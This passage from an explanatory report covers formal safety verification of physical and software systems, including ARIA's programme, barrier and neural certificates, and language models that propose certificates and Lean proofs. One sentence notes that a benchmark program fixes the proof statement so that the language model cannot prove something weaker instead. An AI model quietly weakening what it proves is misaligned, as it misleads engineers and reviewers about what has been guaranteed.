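The toolkit is still meant to handle physical systems. Ammann wants users to be able to combine several kinds of model, including hybrid automata, differential equations and random processes. An engineer could model a generator and its safety switches as a hybrid automaton, model customer demand as a random process, and prove properties of the combined system.

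Ammann also wants the toolkit to cover states that no finite list of numbers can describe, which could include the exhaust gas travelling towards an engine's sensor. But a language that can express more systems does not make them easier to prove safe, and the undecidability results for hybrid automata still apply.

The toolkit is therefore meant to accept many kinds of proof, so that an AI can use whichever works. Ammann's list includes barrier functions, control barrier functions and neural certificates, which are neural networks trained to do a similar job. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a theory project at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, which work for systems with random behaviour.

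A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next. The simplest such certificate is therefore the earlier section's barrier certificate for random noise, with c set to zero. If the quantity is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 20 at every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever becoming unsafe.

A "reach-avoid" version can also show that the system reaches its goal. It requires the quantity to fall on average by some fixed amount at each step until the system gets there. If that amount is 0.01, a run takes at most 100 steps on average to reach either the goal or an unsafe state. The chance of reaching an unsafe state is still at most 1 in 20, so the system reaches its goal at least 95 per cent of the time.

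Some other active projects also bear on physical systems. Alessandro Abate, one of ARCH-COMP's organisers, leads one on certifying AI agents that act in the world. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two more, have written about combining Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. If engineers could combine such proofs about the parts of a machine, they might not have to analyse the whole machine at once. Combining proofs has been much harder for physical systems than for software.

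Ammann also includes runtime assurance for physical systems, with a proof about how the main controller, monitor and backup behave together. Another part of the toolkit would warn people when measurements no longer fit the model.

### Did the programme repeat the field's history?

The programme followed the earlier pattern in one respect, since it moved to software and most of the earlier completed proofs were also about software. ARIA began with physical systems partly because verified software no longer seemed ambitious enough, yet within two years it was funding verified software. Its argument that code is a bounded problem also helps explain why the earlier software proofs succeeded. The difference in feedback fits the pattern too, because a team can attack a new firewall every eight weeks, but no grid operator would let it test a new controller on the national network that often.

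However, ARIA did not report that any of the physical projects had failed. The first phase did not require safety proofs, and the second phase, which would have tested the method, never began. ARIA's stated reasons were mostly AI progress and the threat of cyberattacks, so it could have made the same decision even if hybrid systems had been easy to verify. The political purpose had also weakened. If countries were unlikely to agree on gatekeepers in time, a successful grid controller would do less to achieve what Dalrymple had originally wanted.

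The lack of reported failures is only weak evidence that the work was going well, because nearly all the published accounts come from ARIA or the teams it funded. The possible extensions suggest a few teams impressed ARIA, but it has not published enough detail to show how close any of them came to a guarantee.

Faster AI progress explains the first cancellation better than the second. AI good enough to make the £18 million grant unnecessary should also have been able to help engineers model a power grid, yet ARIA still expected cybersecurity to produce results sooner. Dalrymple and Ammann had strong reasons to want physical guarantees to succeed, so ARIA's expectation is some evidence that such guarantees take longer to deliver, but little evidence about whether they are possible.

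Even a successful second phase would have left much of that question unanswered. Supply chains, clinical trials and business processes do not have the fast, continuous dynamics that made aircraft and engines so hard to verify. Of the four projects described above, only the power grid project comes close to those problems.

Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and says ARIA may open another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, so unless ARIA extends it, any team funded through that call would have less than a year to build a physical system and prove it safe.

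## Will AI that writes proofs remove the old obstacles?

AI can now do much of the labour that made software hard to verify, and it has begun to do the same for small continuous systems. It helps less with the amount of computation, which grows as systems get larger, and it cannot make a model match the world or decide what a machine ought to do.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later they had a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents this result and two others.

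AI has also become much faster at translating human proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September 2026, but needed only 30 hours by November. As recently as May, Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks was full of errors.

Mathematicians had already agreed on the exact statements of these theorems, but an engineer who wants to prove a car safe must first write a model and a requirement. Many of Scania's difficulties began at this step.

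### Proofs about software

The proofs that Anthropic's model Claude produced for 123 software libraries cover the compiled code, so they do not rely on the compiler being correct. They total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. They automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

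Never crashing is a modest property, because a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. Claude also proved a much stronger result, that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard.

Other groups combine AI with expert guidance. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers everything a small Linux program does on an ordinary PC processor.

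For comparison, Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, completed them for one more type of processor in stages between April 2024 and August 2026. The seL4 proofs show far more than the absence of crashes, so the two projects are not directly comparable.

### Language models that propose certificates

A language model can suggest a barrier certificate based on what worked on similar systems, much as an experienced engineer would. As with Pegasus, a separate program must then check each suggestion.

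*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 systems with one to eight variables. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of them from a single prompt, and 90 when the program also gave it similar solved systems and listed the conditions its suggestions had broken. GPT-4o solved 17 from a single prompt and 46 with the added help.

Many of these systems were easier than they looked. In one four-variable system, the controller had a separate input for each variable and could cancel most of the only nonlinear term. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept only 32 of the 100 systems for a harder benchmark. It removed 54 because their difficulty was superficial in this way, and 14 because they closely resembled systems already included.

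Their benchmark has 105 systems and asks for Lyapunov functions as well as barrier certificates. These are the results for their own program, which uses a language model to propose certificates and write proofs:

| Systems | Verified without feedback | Verified with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 80 from earlier publications | 54 | 66 |
| 11 harder versions of those | 4 | 7 |
| 14 new ones with five to ten variables | 5 | 8 |

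One of their examples has two variables and a cosine in its equations. The language model proposed a controller and the certificate x₁² + x₂² − 1 (with the sign changed to match the convention used here). SMT solvers, which check whether any values satisfy a set of formulas, confirmed three of the four conditions. The fourth was that no trajectory crosses the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 outwards. Most of the solvers could not handle this condition, and the remaining one ran out of time. The language model therefore wrote a Lean proof that the certificate falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, which Lean accepted on the third attempt.

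The program keeps the statement fixed while the language model works on the proof, so the model cannot prove something weaker instead.

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier programs on the systems each could handle, 51 in all. Together these programs verified 19 under their own rules, but only 11 of those certificates passed when Cao and colleagues removed numerical tolerances and other exceptions. Their own program verified 40 of the 51. However, the benchmark leaves out systems that jump between modes, and only 25 of its 105 systems have five or more variables. It therefore gives little evidence about the large hybrid systems that earlier tools could not handle.

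### How to train a neural certificate

Researchers usually produce a neural certificate (a network that serves as the barrier or Lyapunov function) in a loop, which *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes as a contest between a learner and a falsifier:

1. Train the network to meet the certificate's conditions at a sample of states.
2. Give it to a sound verifier, which checks the conditions at every state.
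3. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, add that state to the sample and train again.

The earlier example of a weight on a spring with friction shows why the second step matters. The weight starts within 0.5 of the origin and must not reach x = 2. We can use the function B = x² + bxy + y² − 0.6, which has one adjustable number, b, instead of a network with thousands of parameters. Along a trajectory, B changes at the rate −bx² − bxy − (2 − b)y².

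Suppose training gives b = 1.8. B then separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. It also falls at all eight sample points around the origin, (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and (±1, ±1), so the candidate looks valid. But the verifier finds that B rises at a rate of 0.25 at (−0.5, 1). After retraining with that point included, b might be 1.5. B then never rises, and the verifier accepts it.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that learning can find certificates in high dimensions, but that a learned certificate carries no guarantee until someone verifies it. Verification has become the bottleneck. In *SCORE* (2026), methods that combined neural networks with SMT solvers could not handle more than two variables within ten minutes, even for a linear system. A statistical method in the same paper reached 500 variables, but it draws conclusions from samples, so it is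 not sound in the sense used here.

Better verifiers help. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes one that can both confirm good certificates and refute bad ones, though its four test systems were small. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (2026) builds the check into training, but its largest control problem was a chain of three pendulums with six variables.

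A short formula is often easier to check than a network. When Cao and colleagues' program found a valid certificate for a polynomial system, SMT solvers confirmed it in under two seconds on average. More complicated systems took longer. The program failed to verify 24 systems, and in 13 of those cases it timed out while working on a Lean proof.

Some researchers accept a weaker check. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) use a probabilistic method to find states that a certificate wrongly labels safe, then improve the certificate for those states. A safety filter based on their certificates had no violations in real autonomous racing. This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from tests, like the record of Auto GCAS.

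### Labour that AI can take over

Finding certificates for small systems used to require a specialist who knew which kind of function to try. A language model can now do much of this work. Writing the proof scripts that KeYmaera X needed for its harder case studies is similar, so it is a good next target for language models.

AI should also make proofs much easier to maintain. If a program can rebuild the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a design change that breaks an old proof is a smaller problem than it was for the engineers who complained about it. Cao and colleagues tested how well a language model repairs its own failed proofs. It fixed 1 of 26 when told only that the proof had failed, and 21 when also given the type and location of the error. A proof that breaks after a design change produces the same kind of error message.

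Translation into formal languages is another kind of labour. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a system that turned the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 message formats. Another program then turned these descriptions into code that is correct by construction. Rockwell Collins' translator for Simulink diagrams took only ordinary programming, which AI does well, so unreadable diagrams should also become less of an obstacle. A component whose equations only its supplier knows will remain an obstacle.

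### Limits that AI eases

Over-approximation will remain necessary for most systems, but AI can make it tighter. Until now, CORA's developers have had to decide by hand where to split a starting set or place an artificial switching surface. An AI system could try hundreds of options, and a bad one would only make the computed set larger. It could also search for a certificate instead of computing a set.

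A harder obstacle is that computation grows with the number of variables, and the most impressive result against it depends on a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable later. Some models of motorway traffic are monotone, because extra cars on one stretch never lead to fewer cars elsewhere.

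If the danger is that some variable gets too high, the worst state in any box is the corner where every variable is at its maximum. One simulation from that corner bounds what can happen from anywhere in the box, even though a box in 1,000 dimensions has 2^1000 corners. Alavi and colleagues used this to train and verify a certificate for a traffic model with 1,000 variables in about nine minutes, and one for a network of 13,659 oscillators based on a power-grid test case in 13 minutes. On a population model with only three variables, their method took six seconds, while two rival methods found no certificate in 12 hours.

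These figures are weak evidence about machines in general. Each oscillator had its own control input, whereas an aircraft has many more variables than controls. The method also treats the system as a black box, so someone has to know in advance that the system is monotone.

Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the embedding can bring back the wrapping effect. For the frictionless spring, the standard embedding gives ranges about 535 times too wide after one full turn, the same factor the box method approaches as its steps get shorter.

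OpenAI's October release also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that logic puzzles of the kind a ReLU network can encode take exponential time in the worst case. The disproof may eventually lead to better algorithms for verifying networks. But it does not show that these algorithms can run in polynomial time, and an algorithm can avoid exponential growth and still be too slow to use.

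Composing proofs about separate parts works if the parts affect each other only weakly. Suppose two parts of a machine have states x₁ and x₂, with dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 0.5x₁. As long as x₂ stays between −1 and 1, x₁ cannot leave that range, because x₁ falls at a rate of at least 0.5 when it reaches 1. The same holds with the two swapped. An engineer can prove each statement separately and conclude that both parts stay in range.

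If the influence is stronger, with dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 2x₁, the machine is still safe because x₁² + x₂² always falls. But x₁ stays in its range only if that range is at least twice as wide as the range for x₂, and the reverse holds for x₂. No pair of ranges can satisfy both conditions, so the proof has to cover the two parts together.

AI could easily find the certificate x₁² + x₂² here. For a machine with 50 strongly connected variables, it would have to find and check a certificate for the whole machine, which splitting was supposed to avoid. Neural certificates can also be built from parts. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) cites a method for networked systems that Zhang, Xiu and colleagues published in 2023. Such methods still need the connections to be weak enough.

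### Limits that AI does not change

Safety is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, so no algorithm can correctly decide it for every automaton, and that includes any AI system, however capable. Better AI can still make failed proof searches rarer for a particular machine.

AI cannot prove that a model matches the real machine. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Barriers* that wind or a payload can change a drone's behaviour enough to compromise its safety, even if its controller has a formal guarantee. Their drone learns about such disturbances as it flies and behaves more cautiously when its estimates are uncertain. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on assumptions about how smooth the drone's motion is.

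They measure the uncertainty with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In outline, engineers compare a model's predictions with 99 measured flights and sort the errors by size. The error on the next flight then has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of them. This requires no knowledge of aerodynamics, but the next flight must resemble the measured ones, which it might not in a storm.

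AI can still help find errors in a model. It can search flight records for cases where the model's predictions were wrong and suggest effects that the engineers left out, which is likely to improve the model.

### Do cheap proofs move the risk into the specification?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. A team that spends years on a proof has many chances to notice that it is proving the wrong thing. If an AI writes the model, the specification and the proof in an afternoon, perhaps nobody will read any of them carefully.

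Even a careful reader can misjudge what a proof covers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers that OpenAI published in December 2026 about unusual four-dimensional spheres. Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, but that proof did not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

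Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a person means and what a program does. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of the 2 or deleting both. A proof can show that the code meets one of these specifications, but, as Lahiri points out, only the user can say which one is correct.

AI can help the user notice such problems. A program called TiCoder generates several versions of the code, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to pick the correct output. In a study of 15 professional developers, those using TiCoder judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often.

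Another method is to test the specification with outputs that are known to be wrong. Lahiri describes a specification for code that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that an empty result always satisfies it.

The same method works for physical systems. Suppose the specification for a thermostat is that the room never gets colder than 15 degrees. An AI system could test the specification by proposing a controller that never turns the heater off. This controller meets the specification, although the room in the first section would head towards 50 degrees. The engineer would then add an upper limit. The AI might respond with a controller that keeps the room at 20 degrees by switching the heater hundreds of times a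 second, which would soon wear out the relay. The model has no variable for wear, so somebody has to recognise this problem using knowledge from outside the model.

AI could recognise many such problems too, since its training data includes a great deal about heaters and relays. It would probably have caught some of the contradictions in Scania's requirements. But most of Lahiri's evidence comes from small programming exercises, where it is easy to tell whether an output is right. Specifications written by language models caught only one in eight of a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. AI can show people exactly where they disagree about what a system should do, but they still have to decide.

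### Who accepts the proof?

Mathematicians do not always find a checked proof satisfying. After OpenAI proved a result in quantum computing, Henry Yuen, who works in that field, wrote of the Lean proof in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that it "doesn't give me any understanding." OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as raw research data that experts still have to turn into understanding.

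Once a trustworthy checker has accepted a proof, a regulator has less need to understand every step, but still has to understand what the proof shows and assumes. That was why government reviewers compared the formal model of Rockwell Collins' security processor with its microcode. AI could save reviewers time by preparing such a comparison and pointing out the doubtful places. If the same AI also wrote the model and the proof, reviewers would have good reason to check its work themselves.
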